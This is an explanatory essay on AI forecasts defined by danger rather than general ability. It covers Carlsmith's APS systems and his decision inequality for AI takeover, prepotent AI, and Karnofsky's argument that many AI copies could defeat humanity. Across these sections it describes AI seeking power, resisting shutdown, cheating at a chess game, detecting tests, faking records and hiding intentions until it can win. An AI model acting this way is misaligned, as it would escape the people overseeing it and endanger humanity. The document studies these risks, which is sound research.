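# AI Milestones Defined by Danger Rather Than by General Ability

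## Why some forecasts date danger instead of general ability

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone. Most published timelines give a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means roughly an AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A smaller group, mostly by people who study how AI could cause a catastrophe, uses danger-defined milestones, which mark a point in AI development by what makes AI dangerous rather than by how generally able it is. Some of these forecasts estimate when AI systems will be able to plan and to understand power. Others estimate when AI could take control away from people, or when it will be too late to change course.

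### What a timeline forecast contains

A careful forecaster spreads her forecast over many years, giving one probability that the event happens by 2030 and another that it happens by 2040. Her median is the year by which she thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. She also needs resolution criteria, the stated rules for deciding whether the event has happened. Without them, two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the forecast came true.

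The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed AI experts and practised forecasters in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panel agrees that it exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does happen, the experts gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

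The supposition matters. "Median 2050" sounds like an even chance of AGI by 2050, but half of 80% is 40%, and the even chance falls somewhere in the later 2050s. (The sum is rough, because the middle answers to two questions need not come from the same person.)

A change of wording can move the date much further than that. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and researchers checked, reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work, it was 2116. According to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029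 and a 50% chance by 2033 as of February 2026. Metaculus defines AGI by four conditions, which Sarma and colleagues judge to be a lower bar than many common definitions.

Forecasters also differ in what they assume about the world. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, tracks a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without AI ones. In August 2026 the group's most bullish member put 50% on reaching it before 2029. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected it in 2027. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would follow before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The group had explained in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its dates describe progress as fast as is technically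 feasible, rather than predicting what governments and companies will allow.

A median forecast summarises people's current judgement, and a whole field's judgement can err in one direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting political events) and the general public had expected far too little progress. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

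The term AGI also lacks an agreed definition. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Sarma and colleagues list seven other definitions found in forecasts and industry talk. At the end of 2025, commentators were already arguing over whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 qualified. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, thought it did not because it could not, for example, run a vending machine at a profit. But she thought the question was hardly worth arguing about, because the term "practically begs to be watered down".

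The term "transformative AI" describes AI by its effect instead of comparing it with human abilities. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. He wanted a more inclusive term than AGI. An AI that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did, while lacking many human abilities.

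### Why a planner has some reason to want power

Writers who forecast when AI will become dangerous are mostly concerned with existential catastrophe. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of this, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest example, but Carlsmith's argument concerns disempowerment, in which AI systems that people no longer control permanently deprive them of the ability to decide their collective future.

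The danger starts with misalignment. Carlsmith calls an AI system's behaviour misaligned when its designers did not intend it and the cause is a problem with the system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price is incompetent rather than misaligned, since it was trying to do what its designers wanted. A misaligned system is more like an employee who steals from the company than one who gives a bad presentation. Misalignment is worrying because the system may be very good at doing something nobody wanted.

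Most misaligned behaviour would not threaten humanity's future. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends power only to town A, though its designers meant it to serve town B as well. People in town B may suffer badly, but the system uses only the control it already has and does nothing to stop engineers from correcting it. It would be seeking more control if it hacked into extra computers to plan its deliveries better, or resisted when the engineers tried to take it off the grid.

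An AI might seek power because power helps with almost any objective. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead", meaning that even a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to keep anyone from switching it off. Money, computing power and a wider choice of actions are also useful for most goals. This idea is called instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with very different final goals will find many of the same intermediate goals useful. Carlsmith points to an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI agents played hide and seek. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, yet they learned to seize the blocks and ramps in the room and to lock away the ramps that the seekers needed. This is a toy case, and the experimenters did not try to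 discourage the behaviour.

Critics question the step from saying that power would be useful to an AI to saying that the AI will pursue it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) grants that money would serve many of his goals, but says he still wouldn't rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He argues that supporting a forecast of catastrophe requires showing that many AI agents would pursue power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity, and he finds no good argument for that. He says the usual examples of AI systems with badly specified goals involve very simple systems, whereas a language model understands that curing cancer does not justify every means. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give people tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.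 This is weak evidence, since a model may behave differently as an agent with a task to finish than it does in conversation, but it is not needed for his logical point that an agent may not pursue everything that would be useful to it.

Carlsmith had answered part of this objection earlier. He concedes that people are restrained about power, but says this is partly because power is usually hard to get. Few people try to found a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes an intermediate position. He models an agent that always chooses the option with the highest expected value by its own goals, and an observer who knows nothing about those goals. He finds that power is a convergent goal, but that in many situations nobody can rank the agent's options by power without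 first knowing its goals, so the result often gives no prediction. It predicts more for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. If Tarsney is right, the worry gets stronger as more power comes within an AI's reach, which is a reason to watch in particular for the point at which an AI could gain that much power.

### Ability, tendency and deployment

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes three things that people often conflate when they argue about dangerous AI: what a system can do, what it tends to do, and what people have let it do. A system's capabilities are the behaviours it can perform under ideal conditions. Its propensities are the behaviours it tends to display in real use, with ordinary prompts and safety mechanisms in place. What people let it do depends on the setting they deploy it in, the resources it can reach there, and the permissions they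 give it.

*SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in advanced models, argues that loss of control requires both strong capabilities and a propensity to use them to take control. It cites an experiment in which researchers told AI agents to win against a chess engine, and some agents that were losing cheated by manipulating the game. That tendency is unwelcome, but cheating at chess does not amount to loss of control. Conversely, a system could have alarming abilities and no inclination to misuse them. Carlsmith's argument puts these elements in separate premises: that powerful planning systems become possible to build, that aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look good enough to use, and that some of those in use go on to seek power in harmful ways.

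Tendencies are harder to measure than abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently than they would in use. Deployment is a human choice and can lag behind ability. Cotra gives the example of an AI that could run a power station through robots while the owners still employ people to do it.

Finally, a marker of danger can be necessary, meaning there is no danger without it, or sufficient, meaning its presence guarantees danger. Cotra's preferred milestone is a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems that, together with the chips, power supply and robots that sustain them, could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. AIs that killed everyone before reaching that point would also bring about their own end, so self-sufficiency is necessary for human extinction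 if the AIs want to survive. It is not sufficient, because AIs that could survive without people might not want to harm them. Nor is it necessary for a takeover that leaves people alive, since Cotra thinks it plausible that AIs could control the world while still depending on people for key physical tasks.

A marker's date limits the probability of danger differently depending on whether the marker is necessary or sufficient for danger. A forecaster who gives a necessary marker a 30% chance of arriving by 2035 should give danger at most a 30% chance by then, because danger cannot start before the marker does. If the marker is sufficient, she should give danger at least a 30% chance. Carlsmith chose his conditions to err on the side of "necessary", and warns that they include some systems that may pose little threat. He has not heard of a good capability threshold that is both necessary and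 sufficient, and he doubts that one exists.

### The case against dating AGI

AGI is a poor marker of danger if danger does not need full generality. An AI that outperformed the best human hackers, strategists and persuaders might be a serious threat while failing at many ordinary jobs, so Carlsmith requires superiority only at some set of tasks that bring power in today's world. Sarma and colleagues also expect that dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biological research and persuasion may come before AGI on any definition, and they note that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have tied their safety rules to specific dangerous capabilities for this reason. They add that a system might do most economically valuable work, and so count as AGI, without forming and pursuing goals of its own. General ability is still relevant. If pressed for a more precise threshold, Carlsmith would choose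 machines that do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers, though he thinks the danger could come earlier.

Transformative AI avoids this difficulty, since an AI with a few formidable abilities can qualify. But it is defined by its effects, so it gives little warning of them. Carlsmith observes that an AI that disempowered everyone would certainly have transformed the world, but that this transformation is what a risk analyst is trying to forecast. In his words, "it's the result, not the cause." The date is also hard to identify. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker for which both Karnofsky and Carlsmith wrote, explained that it meant the time when a transformation becomes more or less locked in, which may come well before anyone feels it. It gave the example of the Industrial Revolution, whose eventual impact may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, though nobody alive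 then could have confirmed it. Karnofsky was helping a funder decide how much a cause matters, and for that purpose the size of the effect is the right thing to define. He also offered a second, more detailed definition with tests closer to ability, such as AI that can do, at similar cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016.

Which date is worth forecasting also depends on the decision it will inform. Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* began with conversations about careers. Someone deciding whether to spend years in training needs to know the last date on which her work could still make a difference, which may fall years before anyone deploys a superhuman AI. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that governments should base safety and security measures on what AI can do, because a dangerous ability can matter before it is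 widely used, while labour and education policy can wait for signs in the economy.

Writers who find these reasons persuasive still disagree about what to date instead. Carlsmith chooses the arrival of a single system with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Others ask when AI could disempower humanity if it tried. Kokotajlo asks when people who want to reduce the risk will no longer be able to do much about it. Some hold that no threshold marks the danger.

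## The view that danger comes from a combination of three properties

Carlsmith forecasts when people will be able to build what he calls an APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) system. He set out the idea in 2021, while working at Open Philanthropy. He later joined the AI company Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models.

The arrival of APS systems is the first of six premises, and each premise assumes that the earlier ones hold. By 2070:

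1. People will be able to build APS systems at a cost they can afford.
2. They will have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways and do more than a trillion dollars of damage between them.
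5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether the claims were true. He first estimated the probability of the whole chain at about 5%, and a year later at above 10%.

An APS system could be perfectly obedient. The first premise is only that people can build the kind of system the later premises are about, so it could come true before anyone builds one. Capability is on the list because it makes a system's attempts to gain power worth worrying about. Planning and awareness are on the list because a system without them could not notice that power would be useful to it. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but does not resist, whereas a capable planner might work against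 the people cleaning up after it.

### Advanced capability

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, done very well, bring significant power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and strategy in business, politics and war. A system could qualify through hacking and persuasion alone.

The details of the definition set a higher bar than "better than the best hacker" suggests, because the system should be able to automate the tasks almost fully. It may consist of many smaller systems working together, and for some tasks it probably would, since no single person does them alone. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who reviewed the report, makes this point in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, which also contains Carlsmith's replies. Garfinkel's example is the International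 Space Station, which took thousands of people with different skills and many pieces of software. An AI that designed better valves than any human engineer but left everything else to people would not have automated that sort of engineering.

One problem with using AGI as a marker is that people use the term loosely. Some mean a human-like ability to learn new tasks, which Carlsmith thinks they too easily confuse with the ability to perform them. He writes that the term sometimes means little more than "you know, the big AI thing".

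Carlsmith thinks the danger requires neither AGI nor superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Carlsmith also objects that the term "transformative AI" names the result rather than the cause. Some versions of that idea require a particular rate of economic growth, and he notes that AI could disempower people without first producing it.

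The bar is low enough that some harmless systems meet it. Carlsmith accepts this because he was aiming for a necessary condition, and he asks readers to account for the harmless systems when they assign probabilities to the whole argument. Garfinkel suggested a narrower definition to Open Philanthropy, under which an APS system is one that can accurately predict that certain actions would probably give it great and lasting power over its users. This would exclude systems with no route to power.

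Carlsmith kept his own version for two reasons. First, he had deliberately tied capability to the world of 2021, because APS systems might arrive after everyone had strengthened their defences, and systems that would have been formidable in 2021 might then gain little. Second, Garfinkel's wording would include a program that can work out how to seize power but does not use its plans to pursue anything, and Carlsmith wants to exclude it.

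This is a fair reply for an argument in six steps, since the later steps can deal with the harmless systems. It is less satisfying for someone who takes only the date from the first step. That date is at best a lower limit, and it can miss some routes to danger. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini describe three ways in which AI systems might gain power, and only one depends on outstanding ability. Software is easy to copy, so a very large population of capable AIs might gain power by cooperating. People might also hand power over, as an army would if it gave AI control of its drones. A closely cooperating population might count as one system under Carlsmith's definition, but a mediocre system that people put in charge of something important would not meet it.

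### Agentic planning

A system engages in agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, based on models of the world. Carlsmith's examples are a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it, and one who works out the safest way to cut down a tree and then cuts it down. Such a person uses her picture of the world to predict what would follow from each action, and picks the actions whose results she likes best. Carlsmith prefers "planning" to "trying" because people will happily say that a microwave is trying to heat their food, but are less tempted to say that it plans to.

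Carlsmith sets no conditions on what goes on inside the system. It only has to come close enough to choosing in the way just described that treating it as a planner, with a model of the world and objectives, predicts what it does. People dispute whether even humans really choose this way, but he thinks that doesn't matter here. An observer could therefore call a neural network a planner without finding a plan written down inside it. Carlsmith accepts the drawback that it may be hard to tell whether a given system passes.

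His definition also omits much of what people associate with the word "agent". The system need not maximise anything in the mathematical sense, and its objectives may be complicated or short-term, or vary between situations. It might plan only when given a task, or be able only to answer questions, and it need not be able to modify itself or keep learning after training. This avoids disputed theories about minds, but it also means the definition includes agents with little reason to want power. For example, a system whose only objective is to finish a job in the next ten minutes can be an agentic planner. Carlsmith had to return to this gap in 2024.

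### Strategic awareness

An agentic planner has strategic awareness if its models of the world represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining and keeping power over people and its surroundings. Loosely speaking, it could work out about as well as a human what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off. This differs from situational awareness, which is an AI system's knowledge of what it is and its circumstances. A system might recognise that it is a language model taking a test and still have a poor idea of what it could do with a stolen server.

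Strategic awareness comes in degrees, so there may be no particular day on which AI acquires it. It also requires a system to use what it knows when it makes plans. A language model that can write a good essay on how coups succeed has some knowledge of power, but it has strategic awareness only if that knowledge helps determine which plans it follows.

Carlsmith expects developers to find this property hard to leave out. They train language models on enormous amounts of internet text, which makes it hard to limit what the models understand about their own strategic position. In his comments for Open Philanthropy, Garfinkel gives the example of an autonomous weapon. To be useful, it has to predict which of its actions would kill someone, and it is hard to see how engineers could give it that ability without also letting it predict that killing its overseer would prevent the overseer from shutting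 it down. He is less sure that the problem is unavoidable if engineers design the planning process themselves instead of letting it emerge from training.

### Six test cases

A thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature, but it does nothing close to planning because it has no model of what would happen if it acted differently. Carlsmith puts forest fires and balls rolling downhill in the same group.

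AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, plans by looking ahead through possible sequences of moves and choosing between them. But it models only the game and cannot represent what it would gain from more computing power, so it has no strategic awareness. It also lacks advanced capability, because although it plays better than the best humans, playing Go well gives nobody much power.

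Self-driving cars also plan, as far as Carlsmith could tell without investigating closely. He understood that they plan routes on a fairly sparse map and make short-term predictions about other road users. Neither the map nor the predictions are broad enough to give the cars strategic awareness.

AlphaStar, another DeepMind program, plays the strategy game StarCraft. It carries out complex, flexible strategies over long stretches of play, which a spectator would naturally call planning. Carlsmith leaves open whether the program does something close to representing the long-term consequences of its actions and choosing based on them.

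GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, learned to predict text that people had written. Such a model might do something like planning as it produces a sentence, but the planning may not be evident from the sentence. Even if the model represented the world in enough detail for strategic awareness, it would have that property only if it used this representation to make plans.

A model like GPT-3 can complete an excellent business plan from its opening words without agentic planning, because it does not choose its words to bring about a result. An agent that wrote the same plan because it expected the reader to act on it and wanted the outcome would be engaging in agentic planning. Since the two documents could be identical, a single output is little evidence either way, and an observer would have to see how the system behaves as its circumstances change.

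In 2021 Carlsmith judged that existing AI systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both.

### Is "agency" too vague?

Garfinkel told Open Philanthropy that the idea of an APS system was a large improvement on AGI and transformative AI, but he was uneasy about relying on a system's "objectives". He gave the example of a couch potato who mostly stays at home playing video games, runs errands and occasionally works on a skill. This person is strategically aware, and he is an agentic planner, since he considers going to the gym and decides against it. Yet he is nothing like the single-minded agent that the phrase "pursuing objectives" brings to mind. Garfinkel thought the phrase also makes harmless behaviour look fragile, as if an engineer had strapped thousands of rockets to an object and had to place each one exactly right to keep it still. A couch potato whose tastes changed a little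 would not start trying to seize power.

Carlsmith replied that couch potatoes do have objectives, such as eating snacks, watching good films and avoiding hassle. He thought the hard part was building a couch potato that also outperforms humans at science, hacking and military strategy, because with that much ability even modest objectives could lead to worrying behaviour. But he conceded that some excellent scientists are rather like couch potatoes in other respects, so it isn't hard to imagine making a system much better at science without making it much more power-seeking.

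That concession matters more for the later premises than for the first. The couch potato is an example of an agent that can plan and understand power and still be no threat. It doesn't show that the definition is too vague to use, because an unambitious AI scientist could still be an APS system.

The word "planning" caused a more serious disagreement. Garfinkel used it for a process in which a system improves its way of acting by running simulations instead of gaining real experience. He couldn't see how a simple network of any size could plan once its developers had fixed its internal settings. Carlsmith used the word for how a system decides what to do in a particular case. A network with fixed settings could still predict the results of several actions and choose one on that basis, which he would count as planning. So the two could disagree about whether the same network was capable of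 planning. Carlsmith's prediction test gives them a way to settle this, but a forecasting question about only when AI would "engage in agentic planning" would lead to the same disagreement.

Carlsmith lists confusion about these ideas among the most likely ways his argument could mislead. He considers dropping them and talking only about AI systems that cause catastrophes, but that would give no reason to expect a catastrophe. The strongest reason he knows of is that power helps with most objectives, and this applies most clearly to systems that plan in pursuit of objectives. Anyone who drops the concept of agency therefore needs a different explanation of the danger, and some writers offer one.

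Some theorists have tried to show that advanced AI must have goals, using what philosophers call coherence arguments. As Bales and colleagues describe them, these arguments hold that an AI can avoid undesirable forms of manipulation only if it behaves as though it maximised expected utility, meaning the value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. On this view, a sufficiently advanced AI would avoid such manipulation, so it would maximise expected utility and therefore have goals. Critics reply that the link between avoiding manipulation and maximising expected utility is less straightforward. Bales and colleagues regard whether AI will have goals as unsettled. Carlsmith set out to avoid relying on utility maximisation, so he does not need the coherence arguments. He argues that people will want to build planners because they are useful.

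### Many narrow services instead of one planner

The engineer Eric Drexler disputes this. According to Bales and colleagues, he argues that people could build advanced AI that has no goals in the relevant sense, and that they would be wise to do so. Useful AI might then come as many specialised services, with no planner among them.

Carlsmith concedes much of this. Translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to require planning or strategic awareness, at least at the level AI had reached by 2021, and developers who fear the risks may avoid building planners. He thinks APS systems may turn out not to matter much. He also warns that arguments of the form "humans use this ability for the task, so AI will need it too" have a poor record. The self-driving cars of 2021, for example, had little of the broad understanding that people might have expected driving to require.

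He still expects planners, mainly because many valuable tasks involve new situations that leave little room for trial and error. In his replies to Garfinkel, he imagines a system that lands on an unfamiliar planet and has to build a working car out of strange materials by a deadline. He finds it very hard to see how it could do this without predicting the results of its actions. His second reason is that building planners may be the most efficient way to obtain a skill, even if the skill doesn't require planning. Similarly, if the cheapest tables are made of flammable wood, people have an incentive to make flammable tables, though buyers would pay just as much for fire-resistant ones. Lastly, planning could appear without anyone intending it. A system trained only to predict text might develop planning because it helps with prediction.

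Garfinkel agreed with the conclusion but found the point about available techniques by far the most convincing. He thinks a learner with enough experience could do anything a planner can. For example, a version of AlphaGo that never looked ahead could in principle match the real one by playing enough games. But real experience takes a lot of resources to gather, so developers will often find it far more efficient to let a system plan. Carlsmith says he would be substantially comforted if he and Garfinkel were wrong and planners had no special advantage.

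Even if every AI system provided only a narrow service, several together might act as a planner. Suppose a company wants to automate the long-term strategy of its chief executive. One system generates plans, and another predicts how each would affect the company's earnings. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider the plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the chosen plan into jobs for further systems. No single system is trying to raise earnings within the law, but together they plan towards that goal and understand the company's strategic position. In Carlsmith's terms, they engage in agentic planning with strategic awareness. People could do some of the jobs as a check, but he expects pressure to remove people from the process as the machines get faster.

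Garfinkel thought this might matter much more than Carlsmith had allowed. He told Open Philanthropy that if the dangerous agent were a network of thousands of models, institutions would be a better guide to its behaviour than human psychology. The trouble might come from how people had connected the models rather than how they had trained each one, and keeping humans in the loop would look more promising. He suggested a definition that excluded loose networks. Carlsmith agreed that a world of such networks would be safer, and that treating Google as a very large human would often lead to bad predictions. But he didn't want readers to conclude that modular AI would have none of the problems he described. He suspected that much of the useful thinking would still happen inside the individual parts, since developers who cannot write basic mental skills by hand would also struggle to assemble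 complex ones by hand.

Carlsmith has since kept to that position while making room for the objection. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, from February 2025, he says that his arguments apply to the whole of an agent built from modular AI parts, but not if people make up significant parts of it. He also thinks that people can probably get a large amount of useful mental work from AI that does not plan coherently, lacks strategic awareness or has goals that extend only a few minutes ahead. His argument therefore no longer depends on useful AI being dangerous, only on people building dangerous agents as well.

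### What an AI needs before it seeks a takeover

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (July 2024), Carlsmith asks what would have to be true for an AI to rationally choose to try to take over the world. The APS definition covers only part of the answer.

Some of the further conditions concern the AI's agency. The AI has to be acting on a plan in the case at hand, not just be able to plan. It also has to stick to its plan, unlike a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and then doesn't. And it has to consider takeover as an option. Most people sent to fetch a coffee never consider taking over the world to make sure they get it, and would reject the idea at once if they did.

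Other conditions concern what the AI wants. It must care at least a little about bringing about some outcome in the world, over a period long enough for a takeover to succeed and be useful. An AI that has five minutes to fetch coffee, for example, has no use for a takeover that takes a month. This condition fills a gap in the 2021 definition, and Carlsmith calls it a generally weak point in the classic arguments for AI risk. Companies want AI to make money over the next year, but that does not show that the AI will care about the whole future.

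Finally, takeover has to look better to the AI than its best harmless alternative. Carlsmith names five things that decide this: how satisfied the AI would be with the alternative, how much it values the world it would control afterwards, how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, how likely it thinks success is, and how much it dreads failing. They fit roughly into one inequality. The AI tries to take over if

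*p*(*A* − *I*) + (1 − *p*)*F* > *B*

where *p* is its estimated chance of success, *A* the value it places on the world after a takeover, *I* the cost of its inhibitions about the route, *F* the value of trying and failing, and *B* the value of the harmless alternative. Suppose failure is worth nothing to the AI, it has no inhibitions, and the alternative is worth 10. If it values a successful takeover at 11, it will try only if it thinks its chance of success is above 91%. If it values a takeover at 100, a chance above 10% is enough.

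The inequality shows how much the older argument, which Carlsmith associates with Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, depends on takeover being easy. If the AI is almost certain to succeed, *p* is close to 1 and its fear of failure stops mattering. If it has a great many routes, it can find one that its inhibitions don't block. For example, an AI with a strong aversion to lying might mislead people in a way that doesn't fit its own idea of a lie. Its choice then depends only on whether *A* is greater than *B*, and almost any lasting goal gives an AI some slight preference for having more control. Bostrom can therefore imagine an AI that takes over the world to make sure it has made the one paperclip it was asked for.

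That argument no longer holds when takeover is difficult. Carlsmith points out that even a 1% chance of failing, and losing the paperclip, would make the plan less appealing to Bostrom's AI. If there are few routes to takeover, developers also have a better chance of blocking them by giving the AI suitable inhibitions. He admits that his 2021 report was "somewhat guilty" of passing over such details.

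In the comments on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the researcher Matthew Barnett went further and argued that an AI might choose not to take over even if it could do so easily. It could sell its labour, grow rich lawfully and buy what it wanted, such as paperclips, without the expense and risk of a war against everyone else, including other AIs. Kokotajlo replied that a takeover need not be violent or illegal, since AIs might invent an ideology so persuasive that people gave up their power willingly. Barnett had limited his argument to violent or unlawful takeovers, so it does not cover this case.

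Carlsmith estimated in 2025 that existing AI agents already met several of the conditions concerning agency and motivation, at least weakly. He expected future agents to meet the rest or come close, but was much less sure about the incentives. That led him to a different marker, the "global vulnerability condition", in which humanity keeps its power only because AIs choose not to seize it, because people succeed in restricting what AIs can do, or through a mix of the two.

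Carlsmith thinks it may well be possible to avoid a single superintelligent AI that could easily take over on its own, partly because other powerful AIs could hold it in check. But people would then be relying on those other AIs, and could still lose control if the AIs joined forces or each separately stopped taking instructions. He therefore thinks the wider condition will be much harder to avoid. It can also begin while every safeguard is working. If a company's security is all that keeps its AI from having a real chance of escaping and taking over the world, the company has already put humanity in that condition.

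## The view that danger begins when AI could disempower humanity

Carlsmith's global vulnerability condition depends on what AIs could do to humanity if they chose to. Other writers define their milestones by that capacity alone, without his conditions about planning and awareness. None of these milestones implies that AI would want to use that capacity.

These milestones differ in how much the AI must be able to do. Roughly from loosest to strictest, they require the ability to change the world in a way people cannot undo, to win a fight against everyone, to take power before anyone can react, or to carry on after every human has died. The order is rough because a milestone that is easy to meet in one respect can be hard to meet in another.

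### Prepotent AI

The earliest of these milestones comes from Andrew Critch of UC Berkeley and David Krueger of Mila, a Canadian AI institute. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, call an AI system or technology prepotent if deploying it would transform humanity's habitat, currently the Earth, in a way that meets two conditions:

1. The transformation is at least as impactful as humanity. Its effects would be at least as significant as everything people have done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
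2. The transformation is unstoppable to humanity. No group of people alive at the time could reverse or stop it, even if everyone in the group suddenly agreed that they should. Changing the form it takes does not count as stopping it.

The first condition roughly matches Karnofsky's idea of transformative AI, so a prepotent AI is a transformative AI that people cannot stop. The second condition assumes unanimous agreement, which excludes technologies that people fail to stop only because they disagree. People have not stopped burning fossil fuels, for example, but they could if they all decided to.

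On his website, Critch describes prepotence as a weaker property than human-level AI, AGI or superintelligence, but still enough to pose a substantial existential risk. It is weaker because an AI doesn't need to match people at everything to become unstoppable. Critch and Krueger compare it to a virus, which can kill a large animal without being more intelligent than the animal in any natural sense. The virus only has to solve the specific problem of getting past the immune system, and the animal dies as a side effect of the virus copying itself.

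"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" describes three abilities that might make an AI prepotent. The first is copying itself and using up physical resources too fast for civilisation to intervene. The second is manipulating nations into giving up control of their resources, and the paper notes that Hitler's speeches and writings did much to bring about the Holocaust. The third is technological autonomy, which means outperforming the combined efforts of the world's best scientists, engineers and industry professionals at independent research. The third ability is very demanding, so only the first two clearly support the claim that an AI could become prepotent without anything like general ability. The spread of viruses and Hitler's influence show that such things are possible in principle, but they are not evidence that an AI is close to doing them.

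The definition also doesn't require agency. Critch and Krueger use "AI system" for any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate. They avoid starting from superintelligence, partly because Bostrom's arguments that it would be unstoppable seem to assume something like a rational agent. A large collection of automated businesses with no common plan could therefore be prepotent, even if none of them met Carlsmith's definition of an APS system.

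A prepotent AI need not be hostile, and people might still be able to steer the changes it causes after losing the power to stop them. Critch and Krueger call a prepotent AI misaligned only if it would make the Earth unsurvivable for humans. They suspect that most possible prepotent AIs would do so, because people need particular amounts of oxygen, clean water, warmth and food, whereas machines can already work under the sea and on Mars. A prepotent AI picked at random would probably leave people with conditions as deadly as those on a planet picked at random. But developers won't choose an AI at random, and Critch and Krueger accept that the real odds depend on how much care people take. They leave open how much care would be enough.

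The scheme gives three dates, for the deployment of transformative, prepotent and unsurvivable AI, which must come in that order but may coincide. A system already in use counts as a deployment of prepotent AI from the moment it becomes prepotent, so a company could reach that milestone without releasing a new product, for example by connecting an existing system to more factories.

### Enough AIs to defeat everyone

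In his 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could overpower humanity through their numbers. By "defeat" he means killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone. He sets aside why they would attack and supposes that, for some odd reason, people keep building AIs that cooperate to overthrow humanity. If such AIs would win, he thinks people should already be worried, even if no one has explained where the AIs' goals would come from.

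Older arguments assumed the AI would have what Bostrom calls "cognitive superpowers", such as the ability to invent weapons that overwhelm every army. Karnofsky finds these arguments plausible but unnecessary. Training an AI model takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that has just trained a model can use the same computers to run a great many copies.

Karnofsky takes his figures from an earlier report by Cotra, which estimated how much computing power transformative AI would need. He assumes that it arrives around 2036, takes 10<sup>30</sup> operations to train and needs 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second to run. The computation used for training could then run the model for 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years, so the developer could run 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Google, more than a hundred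 times the size of the US armed forces, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expects that the number of copies could soon reach billions, because they could earn money to rent more computers and research ways to run more copies on each computer.

The result depends heavily on the ratio between the computing power needed to train the AI and the computing power needed to run it. Karnofsky's figure for running a copy is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. Using her estimate without changing anything else would cut the population to 30 million tireless scientists and engineers, which would still be a formidable opponent. He notes that adopting all of her central assumptions would raise the population, because training would also take more computing power. The calculation covers only how many copies the computers could run, not how well they would work together.

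Karnofsky thinks that switching off the servers would make things harder for the AIs but would not save humanity. The AIs would need what he calls a headquarters, meaning property where they could run servers and build equipment without interference. Human allies, recruited with promises, money or threats, could rent it for them. AIs might also fake their records so that a company believed its servers were doing its work, or they might already operate enough military drones to defend some territory. He expects most of them to behave well until they saw a good chance of winning, as rebels often do, so a few early incidents might not persuade people to stop using AI.

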